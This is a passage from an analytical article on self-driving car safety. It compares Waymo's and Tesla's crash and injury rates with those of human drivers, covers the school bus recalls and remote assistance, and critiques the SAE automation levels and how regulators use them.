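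They also count vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A Waymo car usually collides with a vehicle outside its own fleet, so counting vehicles is the fair comparison. American police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

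Waymo raises the human injury figure because people fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the expected number would fall from 1,024 to about 697 and the reduction from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

### What other researchers found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, took a different approach to unreported crashes in *Rise of the machines*. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes that companies had reported to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 per cent.

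That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. This rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same urban areas, with a 95 per cent range of 60 to 75 per cent. Waymo's cars were, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. They ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, though chance could just barely explain the second difference.

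The figures for single cities and rarer crashes are much less certain. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Its rate of crashes with cyclists, based on three crashes, was 19 per cent above the human rate, with a range from 62 per cent below to 269 per cent above. Waymo's later, larger dataset makes a real increase for cyclists unlikely.

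Waymo's estimated safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on which human drivers its cars are compared with. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and Waymo concentrates on the streets where its cars drive most. Against the lower human figure, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes falls from 90 per cent to about 47. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, whose count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported, but even so its cars' rate is well below the human one.

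Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 81 per cent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of the crashes in which the car was occupied. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much as injury crashes.

Insurance claims data do not depend on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined liability claims from 25.3 million miles of driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so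 having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims are made by other people against the driver, so they reflect fault better than a crash count does. However, Waymo took part in the study, which makes its findings less independent than the institute's.

Both groups compare Waymo with actual human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or distracted. Alert, sober drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a car isn't necessarily "safe" just because it crashes less often than people do.

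Similar calculations for other companies would require their mileage, but only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that files federal reports. This method doesn't need mileage, but it cannot show how often any company's vehicles crash.

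### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a significant comparison. It counts deaths in its category of serious injuries or worse, so at most three of the crashes in the table were fatal, unless there are others for which it has not yet obtained a police report. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal data up to the end of 2024, but human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles they studied.

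They counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is about double Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, not every death, and covers only urban roads other than freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would cover that distance without a fatal crash only about once in 400 attempts, but it would have three or fewer fatal crashes about once in seven. Whether Waymo's mileage is enough to distinguish its fatal crash rate from the human rate therefore depends on which of its three worst crashes killed somebody, and on which human rate one uses. The fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but the data on deaths cannot yet confirm it.

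### Which miles count

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, pointed this out in a discussion that Jones (2025) reproduces in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

The conditions in which the cars are used change whenever a company enters new territory. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's cars had driven only on urban roads that the company had already mapped. Waymo says that none of the cities in its comparison has appreciable snowfall. Its cars had also driven too few freeway miles to analyse separately, while freeways and interstates accounted for 22 per cent of police-reported crashes by human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied.

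A large total can also include very little driving in the conditions that matter. If 1 per cent of Waymo's miles were in heavy rain, that would be 2.7 million miles. Even with no serious injuries in those miles, the rule of three would only put the rate in heavy rain below 1.1 per million miles, which is five times the human rate in all weathers. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a permanent repair. The crash count also provides no evidence about situations the cars have never encountered.

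The system changes too. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software and more than one generation of hardware. The company says that newer miles dominate the total, and that dividing them up would leave too little data for firm conclusions. Its fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 3.9 million a week. At that pace, software that stays in use for eight weeks collects 31 million miles:

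| Outcome | Expected with human drivers in 31 million miles | What one software version could show |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 117 | Even a modest improvement |
| Serious injury or death | 6 or 7 | A lower rate than human drivers, if it had none |
| Death | Less than 1 | A limit about nine times the human rate, if it had none |

So driving can reveal within weeks whether an update has made ordinary injuries much more common, but Waymo will have replaced the software long before it has driven enough miles for us to learn much about deaths. Using the full 271.3 million miles as evidence about the new version requires arguing that it drives at least as well as the old ones. Simulation and regression tests, which rerun old situations on new software, can support that argument, but they may miss a fault that appears only in situations the tests don't include.

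Faults shared by the whole fleet also weaken the statistics. In a simple model, each hidden fault causes *k* crashes before the operator can stop the cars. For the same crash rate, faults then appear only 1/*k* as often, so a clean record is more likely to be luck. The upper limit on the crash rate rises from 3/*n* to 3*k*/*n*. If a typical fault caused five crashes, the required distance would rise from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to nearly 1.4 billion.

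### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles when, in August 2025, it released software that made its cars drive past stopped school buses. Those miles could not have revealed the fault. Most of the fleet received the software in mid-September. The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when, according to NHTSA, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

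The size of the fleet did help expose the problem quickly. In Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm while students were getting off nearby. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing* reported the regulator's reasoning that, with so much driving, similar incidents had probably happened already.

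Waymo's engineers had also noticed that the cars were passing buses more often. They found the cause in October, and on 30 October the company decided to send out a fix before the next scheduled release. Every affected car had the fix by 17 November.

The illegal passes did not show up in the injury statistics, because none of the cars hit anybody. When Waymo announced the recall in December, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A fleet can have such a record and still break a rule that protects children. Passing a stopped bus seldom injures anyone, so the danger could rise for a long time before injuries did.

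Incidents continued after the repair. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, cited 19 incidents documented by Austin's school district. Axios reported that five of them came after the repair. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving when students were travelling to and from school.

Another happened on 12 January 2026, for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. A change to the driving software would not have corrected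 the assistant's answer, so a bound on this risk has to cover remote assistants as well as the car.

In November 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after 17 November 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026.

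Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and police cannot cite a car for a violation that nobody saw or recorded. Total mileage also helps little, since most miles involve no school bus. The number of stopped school buses the cars have met would be a better measure. If cars with the current software, and the assistants who advise them, handled 3,000 such encounters correctly in a row, the rule of three would put their failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

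## What the SAE levels do and do not say about safety

Waymo's driverless cars are level 4, and they would still be level 4 if they crashed ten times as often. The manufacturer assigns the level when it decides what a feature is for and what the people using it have to do. SAE International says in J3016 that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, because the level reflects the manufacturer's "design intention".

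This produces some odd-looking classifications. If the person behind the wheel falls asleep while a level 3 feature is driving, SAE still classes them as the user who is ready to take over. A feature designed for level 5 does not drop to level 4 when it reaches a road it can't handle. A prototype robotaxi is level 4 even while a test driver watches the road and applies the brakes, because the company intends to remove the driver later.

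J3016 sets no maximum crash rate and requires no evidence that a feature works. A feature that sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback can fairly be called level 3 rather than level 4, but SAE adds that this does not show that the feature is unsafe.

The SAE levels don't rank cars by driving skill either. A slow shuttle on a single fenced route can be level 4, and SAE notes that airports have run such vehicles for decades. The fence keeps out cyclists and cross traffic, so the software never has to deal with them. Tesla's Full Self-Driving has the much harder job of handling junctions and traffic lights on ordinary streets, but it is level 2 when the owner has to supervise it. The shuttle's level is higher because nobody has to watch it. Koopman (2024), in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, calls Full Self-Driving the "poster child" for what the industry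 informally calls level 2+.

### Who catches the errors

The level affects what a developer has to show, because it determines whether a person is there to catch the software's mistakes. Suppose that once every 100 hours, a system makes an error that would cause a crash if the supervising driver didn't correct it, and the driver misses one in 1,000 of these errors. The car then crashes once every 100,000 hours on average. To match that rate without a driver, the software would have to make these errors 1,000 times less often.

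A good record under supervision is weak evidence about driving without it, because the crash count measures the software and the driver together. By the rule of three, 300,000 supervised hours without a crash would put the crash rate below one in 100,000 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. But the software in this example would have made about 3,000 dangerous errors in that time. A developer who wants to remove the driver has to count the interventions instead, and work out which prevented a crash.

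### Why supervision weakens

The driver's miss rate is unlikely to stay at one in 1,000 as the software improves. Koopman argues that drivers grow complacent as automation gets better, and that total risk can rise as a result. He illustrates this with a conceptual curve that is not based on data.

Suppose developers make the software ten times better, so that it makes one error in 1,000 hours. An American who drives just under 300 hours a year would see an error about once every three and a half years. If that driver now misses one error in 100, the car crashes once in 100,000 hours, the same rate as before the improvement. If the driver misses one in 20, the car crashes once in 20,000 hours, five times as often as before.

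IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested part of this argument by lending cars to 20 volunteers for a month. They reported in 2020 that people who drove a Volvo with automated steering and speed control were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. Once used to the system, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The study was small, and it followed people getting used to one system rather than using progressively better ones. It also measured hand position and attention, not how many errors the drivers would have missed.

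Supervising can also be harder than driving. If a fire engine has stopped on the motorway ahead, a driver in manual control brakes, but a supervisor has to judge whether the car has detected it, and waiting to find out uses up stopping distance. Koopman also gives the example of left turns across traffic, where a supervisor who has watched a car make 100 of them correctly may be unprepared when it pulls out in front of somebody on the next one.

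Mobileye's founders are more optimistic. In *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that a person and a system can drive safely together because they fail at different times. People lose attention on easy roads in good weather, while systems mostly struggle in difficult conditions. They add that the car needs a good driver-monitoring system to keep the person alert.

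This resembles the argument for using several kinds of sensor, and it has a similar weakness. Unlike a camera paired with a lidar, a driver may become less attentive because the software has worked well all year. In 2022 Koopman wrote that there was no credible evidence that level 2 features made cars safer. Published comparisons often set new, expensive cars against a fleet with an average age of about 12 years.

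### Looking away but staying ready

Mobility Engineering Tech's *Taking 'Eyes-Off' the ADAS Future* reports that at the American media launch of Drive Pilot, a level 3 feature, Mercedes-Benz encouraged drivers to play games on the car's touchscreen while the system drove through Los Angeles traffic. If a driver then has to take over, they need time to work out what is happening outside. Koopman says UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, presumes that drivers will respond within ten seconds. A car travelling at 40 mph covers about 180 metres in that time.

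A level 2 driver can notice a mistake that the software misses, but a level 3 user who is looking at a screen probably won't, so the software must itself detect situations it can't handle. If such a situation arises once every 100 hours, keeping crashes down to one in 100,000 hours means that no more than one handover in 1,000 can fail, for any reason. If the software fails to detect one such situation in 2,000, the person can miss only about one request in 2,000. Koopman considers this detection the hardest part of the design.

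The person also has duties when the system makes no request. SAE International expects a level 3 user to react to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre, which they can feel through the car, but not to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

If the person never responds to a level 3 system's request to take over, the SAE definition lets the system switch off "an appropriate time" after the request. A carmaker can add a function that stops the car in its lane, but SAE treats this as a separate vehicle feature that doesn't affect the level. So if the driver is asleep, one level 3 car might stop in its lane while another might just switch its system off.

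Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes level 3 from level 4 by why you have to drive when prompted. At level 3 you have to drive to stay safe, while at level 4 you have to drive only to reach your destination. Someone who sleeps through the prompt from a level 4 motorway feature should wake up in a parked car, though they may be late.

### What a limited domain makes possible

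A level 4 developer cannot rely on a human backup but can choose where and when the car drives. The developer can therefore claim that the car is safe in those conditions without claiming anything about others.

Suppose a car crashes once in a million hours in ordinary weather and once in 1,000 hours in snow, and it snows 1 per cent of the time. If the car drove in all weathers, it would crash about once in 91,000 hours, mostly in snow. If the developer excluded snow, and the car recognised it and stayed parked 99 per cent of the time it snowed, the car would crash about once in 900,000 hours.

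Excluding a condition helps only to the extent that the car can recognise it. If the car crashed every hour in snow, failing to recognise 1 per cent of snowy hours would worsen the overall rate to about one crash in 10,000 hours. So the less a developer knows about how the car behaves in a condition, the more reliably the car must detect it.

Under J3016, level 3 and level 4 features should monitor their own limits and not operate outside them. For level 2 this is optional, so a carmaker may let drivers use a motorway feature on a road with cross traffic. Limits on place and time are easy to enforce with a map and a clock. Limits on fog and flooding are harder to enforce because the car has to perceive these conditions, and Dietterich's objection applies to anything the network doesn't represent as unfamiliar. Some Waymo cars could slow down for standing water and then drive into it, so partial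 recognition may not be enough.

Conditions can also change during a trip. If a storm arrives suddenly, the car may have to drive through it for a while to reach a place to stop. SAE International allows this, so a developer's safety claim has to cover leaving the excluded conditions as well as avoiding them.

The stop itself may not be very safe, because a level 4 car can satisfy J3016 by stopping in its current lane. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz criticise level 3 for allowing such stops, which they consider unsafe, and want the car to reach the shoulder instead. Their criticism also applies to level 4 as SAE defines it.

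They also warn against setting the limits too narrowly. A feature that works only up to 40 mph has to hand back control whenever traffic goes faster than that, and each handover is a risk. A car that never changes lanes in normal use may still need to swerve if another vehicle cuts in. They therefore want the system to be able to do more than customers are allowed to use it for.

### Other ways to sort driving features

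The level numbers in J3016 are only names for categories, but people read them as successive steps, and a carmaker can present a move from level 2 to level 3 as progress towards level 4. The numbers also do not show the operating conditions. Low-speed shuttles on their own track at Heathrow and Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona have both been labelled "level 4".

Under J3016, level 5 differs from level 4 in having no limited operational design domain. A level 5 car may still have a steering wheel and let its owner drive. Consumer Reports' *Levels of Car Automation* wrongly says that the only difference between the two levels is that drivers cannot take control at level 5.

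Koopman (2021), in *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, argues that people should be able to understand a feature's powers and limits from a single picture. He and Mobileye's founders have each proposed categories based on what the person has to do:

| Situation | SAE level | Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz | Koopman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person drives with some help | Mostly 1 | Eyes-on, hands-on | Assistive |
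| The system drives and a person supervises | 2 | Eyes-on, hands-off | Supervised |
| The system drives and a person on board may look away | 3 or 4 | Eyes-off, hands-off | Automated |
| The system drives with no human driver | 4 or 5 | No driver | Autonomous |
| A trained test driver supervises a prototype | The level the company intends | No separate category | Road testing |

The two schemes differ on level 3. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz see no need to separate it from level 4, since they would require any eyes-off car to reach the shoulder by itself. Koopman places level 3, as J3016 defines it, under "supervised", because the person may have to react to a fault without warning. His "automated" category requires the car to be safe even if nobody responds.

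Koopman also includes jobs that J3016 leaves out, such as making sure children are buckled up and dealing with the aftermath of a crash. In an automated car, a person still has to do these jobs, whereas an autonomous car has to handle them without relying on a responsible adult. These schemes are clearer to drivers than the SAE levels, but a clearer label doesn't make a car less likely to crash, so developers still need separate evidence of safety.

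The standard's defenders reply that critics expect too much from a set of definitions. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how the standard gave engineers a common vocabulary and later took more account of people's roles. The 2021 revision clarified the line between levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). Mobileye's *Hands Off Eyes Off Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2023) reports that even Shashua has called the levels "good for engineers".

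This is a fair answer to anyone who treats level 4 as a safety rating, but a weaker one to complaints about public confusion, because SAE lists law, media and public discussion among the fields where J3016 should be useful. No new edition has addressed those complaints yet, as the 2021 edition is still the published one and the joint revision by SAE International and ISO has only reached a committee draft.

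### Whether laws use the numbers

SAE also intended the levels to help lawmakers decide which vehicles a law covers. Some American states have done roughly this by defining "autonomous" vehicles as those at level 3 or above. Koopman thinks governments should keep the levels out of safety regulations, and praises UN Regulation 157 for not mentioning them.

A law that applies only from level 3 up gives companies a reason to call a feature level 2. They can then sell a car that makes its own turns in city traffic, avoid the stricter rules and leave the owner responsible for supervising it. Koopman proposes defining level 2+ as any level 2 feature that can also take a car through a junction or onto another road, and regulating it like level 3. It is easier for an inspector to see whether a car makes a turn than to establish what its manufacturer intended. But ordinary motorway features would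 stay under the lighter rules, and Koopman says complacent drivers have died using those too.

Recent laws often use words rather than SAE level numbers to describe who has to be ready to drive. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates journeys with a "user-in-charge" from those without one. The UN rules approved in June 2026 apply to "automated driving systems", SAE's collective term for levels 3 to 5. In August 2026 China released a mandatory national standard on safety requirements for "autonomous driving systems", according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Regulators can use such terms to define who has to be ready to drive, then set the safety requirements separately.

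## Which systems reached level 4, and what they were built from

If a driverless service needs firm guarantees, engineered systems should have reached level 4 first. On fenced airport tracks they did, decades ago. On public roads a company's own label settles little, because a prototype counts as level 4 as soon as its maker intends to remove the driver. A fairer test is when each company began to carry members of the public with no employee on board to supervise:

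| Service | First such rides | Reported scale | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | October 2020, suburbs of Phoenix | 4,488 cars (November 2026) | Advise |
| Cruise | February 2022, San Francisco; ended October 2023 | 950 cars (November 2023) | Advise |
| Baidu's Apollo Go | August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing | About 250,000 rides a week (October 2025) | Advise and drive |
| Tesla Robotaxi | January 2026, Austin | Over 1,300 vehicles (December 2026) | Advise, and drive at up to 10 mph |
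| Motional | December 2026, Las Vegas | Fewer than two dozen cars | Advise |

The first three services all began with modular software, and Tesla's end-to-end system came more than five years after Waymo. This seems to support the prediction, although Waymo's software has changed a great deal since 2020.

### Waymo's software, then and now

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the early design used many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turned green. Waymo then gradually moved to fewer, larger models. Thirumalai gave no dates for these steps, but the software in the cars that opened the Phoenix service was evidently much more modular than today's.

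Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes the newer design. One of its examples is a vehicle on fire ahead, with enough clear road to drive past it. The system would handle this roughly as follows:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. It produces a readable list of objects, and also embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning comes from training.
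2. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, recognises from the camera images that a burning vehicle is a reason to turn round or take another route.
3. A "world decoder" takes in the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.
4. A separate validation layer tests these paths.

Waymo trains the model end to end by the usual definition, because error signals pass back through the whole model. The model also has to output objects, their attributes and the road layout in a readable form that engineers and the validation layer can check. The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to copy its behaviour.

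A generative network therefore now does the planning, which engineered systems were supposed to leave to hand-written rules. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described the validation layer as "AI-based" too, although that layer was the obvious remaining place for conventional engineering. It checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, partly with reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

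### What is left of "engineered"

Some of those checks are simple enough to prove correct, such as comparing the braking that a path requires with what the tyres can deliver. Others are harder. Checking whether the path risks hitting a cyclist requires predicting where the cyclist will go, and checking whether it is lawful to pass a bus requires recognising a school bus with its lights flashing. If a network does the predicting and recognising, the validation layer provides a second estimate, which may be very good but isn't a proof.

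The validation layer is more useful the more independent it is of the model that generates the paths. Waymo calls the layer independent, but its December post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the same decoder that generates the paths. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, both the path and those signals may be wrong. The layer may have other inputs that would catch the mistake, but neither post describes them or reports how often the layer blocks a path.

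Waymo's 2026 recalls over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals show that its cars still carry out some bad plans. The August post cites an officer's hand signals as a case where vision-language models help.

Waymo's system still fits the definition of "engineered" used here if the company has written requirements for the parts and tests them separately. But the word now describes how Waymo divides, limits and tests learned components, and no longer means that people wrote the driving rules. Bosch's mobility technology chief, Mathias Pillin, made a similar distinction at a conference in 2025, saying that the company keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning but can train them together, so the interfaces adapt during training.

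This change also affects the evidence from driven miles. In autumn 2025, before Waymo published its account, Yoshida asked several engineers about rumours that the company was changing its design (*Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*). Koopman said that an end-to-end Waymo would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that safety data carried over to it would be suspect. A Waymo spokesperson replied that pure end-to-end models weren't enough to guarantee safety at scale. Both were partly right, since Waymo trains its model end to end but has kept readable outputs and a separate check. Its crash rate stayed well below the human one while the software changed, which is reassuring, but without dates for the change nobody can say how many of the 271 million miles were driven with the present design.

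### Cruise, Baidu and two newcomers

Cruise, which General Motors owned, opened driverless rides in San Francisco sixteen months after Waymo started in Phoenix. Yoshida classes it as a modular system. In the crash that Koopman and Widen describe, on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet.

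Pulling over after a collision is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition. The rule was reasonable, but it caused harm because it relied on perception errors, much as in the Tempe crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, both because of the software and because it judged that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's engineered system was among the first to reach level 4, but the company lost the right to run it in under two years. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

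Baidu received permits for fully driverless commercial rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. Its open-source Apollo platform divides driving into perception, prediction, planning and control. Like Waymo, Baidu has since moved towards larger models, announcing a foundation model for level 4 driving in May 2024.

Motional, which Hyundai controls, nearly closed in 2024. On 2 December 2026 it began driverless rides through Uber along the Las Vegas Strip and in two other districts, according to Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). The same cars had carried Uber passengers since March with a person behind the wheel. AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026) reports that the company had driven more than a million autonomous miles in the city, including those with a safety operator. A few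 days of driverless service with fewer than two dozen cars is too little evidence to favor either learned or engineered systems.

Wayve would be a more informative case because it uses end-to-end software and is a separate company from Tesla. Wayve and Uber announced in June 2025 that they would trial level 4 cars in London, but Wayve's main business is selling software to carmakers, starting with features that a driver supervises.

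### Mercedes steps back from level 3

Drive Pilot was the first level 3 feature that American drivers could buy. It arrived in 2023 on the Mercedes-Benz S-Class and the electric EQS. WardsAuto reports that it worked only up to 40 mph and only in California and Nevada. Such narrow limits make it easier to argue that a system is safe. The German version reached 95 km/h (59 mph).

Mercedes left its Level 3 system out of the updated S-Class for the 2026 model year, and none of the reported reasons was a safety failure. The company told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered the state-by-state rules and the value to customers. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites rising costs and changes among suppliers. According to Heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, too few customers wanted a feature that had so many restrictions and could require them to take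 over within seconds.

The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, handles city traffic but is level 2, so the driver has to supervise it throughout. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes would mainly have to add duplicate systems for steering, braking and power to raise it to level 3. The company still plans a level 3 feature for speeds up to 81 mph, though Heise considers it almost certain that this generation of the S-Class won't get one.

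Mercedes has also begun testing a level 4 S-Class in Abu Dhabi. Soares, writing for the supplier NVIDIA in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, says the planned robotaxi will run end-to-end and classical software together. Mercedes was the first to reach level 3 in America, with a tightly limited feature, but later replaced it with one that does much more, though Mercedes promises less for it.

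### Tesla removes its safety monitors

Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of Full Self-Driving, the end-to-end software it sells to car owners as a level 2 feature. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each. Tesla had reported 14 crashes by February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

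Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. At first it moved them to a car that followed behind, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. The service stayed small for months. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (July 2026) cited a tracker that had counted roughly 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston.

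Growth since then has been very fast. On 3 September Tesla introduced the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. By December the fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, who cites the same tracker. The Austin service area had reached 689 square miles, though customers reported that they could not get a ride everywhere in it. Tesla's total of miles without a monitor grew like this:

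| Date in 2026 | Total miles reported |
|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 |
| Early September | 1 million |
| 18 October | 3.1 million |
| 2 December | 10 million |

Kothari notes that Tesla did not say whether the last figure includes supervised driving. Judging by the other figures, driverless miles alone could account for it. Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) reports that Tesla drove 558,000 driverless miles in its best week up to mid-October. By early December it was driving about 230,000 a day, or 1.6 million a week, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). If the weekly figure rose steadily between those dates, the cars added about 7 million miles, which brings the total to 10 million.

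### Tesla's crash record

In July, Tesla's executives claimed that this record included "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That claim depends on what counts as "notable", because Tesla's own filings with NHTSA show three driverless crashes a month from May to July.

In the critical blog *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) counted 24 driverless crashes up to the end of September, including nine in August and six in September, and presented this as a deterioration. However, by Tesla's mileage figures, the fleet had driven fewer than half a million driverless miles by the end of July and drove about 1.5 million more in the next two months. The crash rate therefore seems to have fallen by about half, from one per 50,000 miles in the earlier period to one per 100,000 in the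 later one.

Most of these crashes were minor, and other drivers caused many of them. In the IIHS study of federal crash reports, only 22 per cent of the reports described a crash that a person would, or might, have reported to the police. If the same share holds for Tesla, its cars had about five such crashes in 2 million miles, or 2.6 per million. The study's figures give about 1.3 per million for Waymo and 4 for human drivers. But five crashes are so few that Tesla's true rate could be as low as Waymo's or higher than human drivers'.

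Tesla's injury record looks better. Its first robotaxi safety report covered the 3.1 million miles to 18 October. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), Tesla claimed no injuries and no airbag deployments over that distance, where human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes and four crashes with airbag deployments. But in September a driverless Model Y hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, and a passenger said they had sought medical care, according to a federal filing reported in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Even counting that as an injury crash, a fleet as dangerous as the human drivers in Tesla's comparison would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of having so few. The comparison is the weak point, because Tesla chose it and because, as of July, its cars had not yet used faster roads without someone on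 board.

The Cybercab had eight crashes in two months. Four happened in driverless service at 8 km/h or less, while the two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds in tests with a driver aboard, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified a car without conventional controls. It is also reviewing a petition, supported by three videos, which alleges that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, but it has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

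### When a person drives from a desk

Electrek reports that in May 2026 a Tesla Model Y stopped on a dead-end street in Houston and could not get out. A remote operator took control, drove it onto a grass slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Remote operators had earlier driven Tesla robotaxis into a metal fence and a construction barricade. Motorhead counts five such crashes, three of them since January 2026, and found none among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

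Crash reports cannot show how often remote driving goes well. Remote driving does not disqualify a system from level 4. The Houston car had stopped safely by itself, which is all the fallback requires. But the service does depend on people for a job the software can't yet do.

Waymo's remote staff, half of whom work overseas, only advise the car, with one exception. The company told the US Senate that a trained agent can use a tool to move a stuck car forward at 2 mph, but that nobody has used it outside training. Advice can also be wrong, as it was when a Waymo assistant failed to recognise a school bus. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo, Tesla, Motional and four other companies refused to say how often their cars need help. Without a rate of requests per mile, outsiders can't compare how much human backup each service uses, and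 a low crash rate could be due more to that backup in one fleet than in another.

### Is a better level 2 system a "false summit"?

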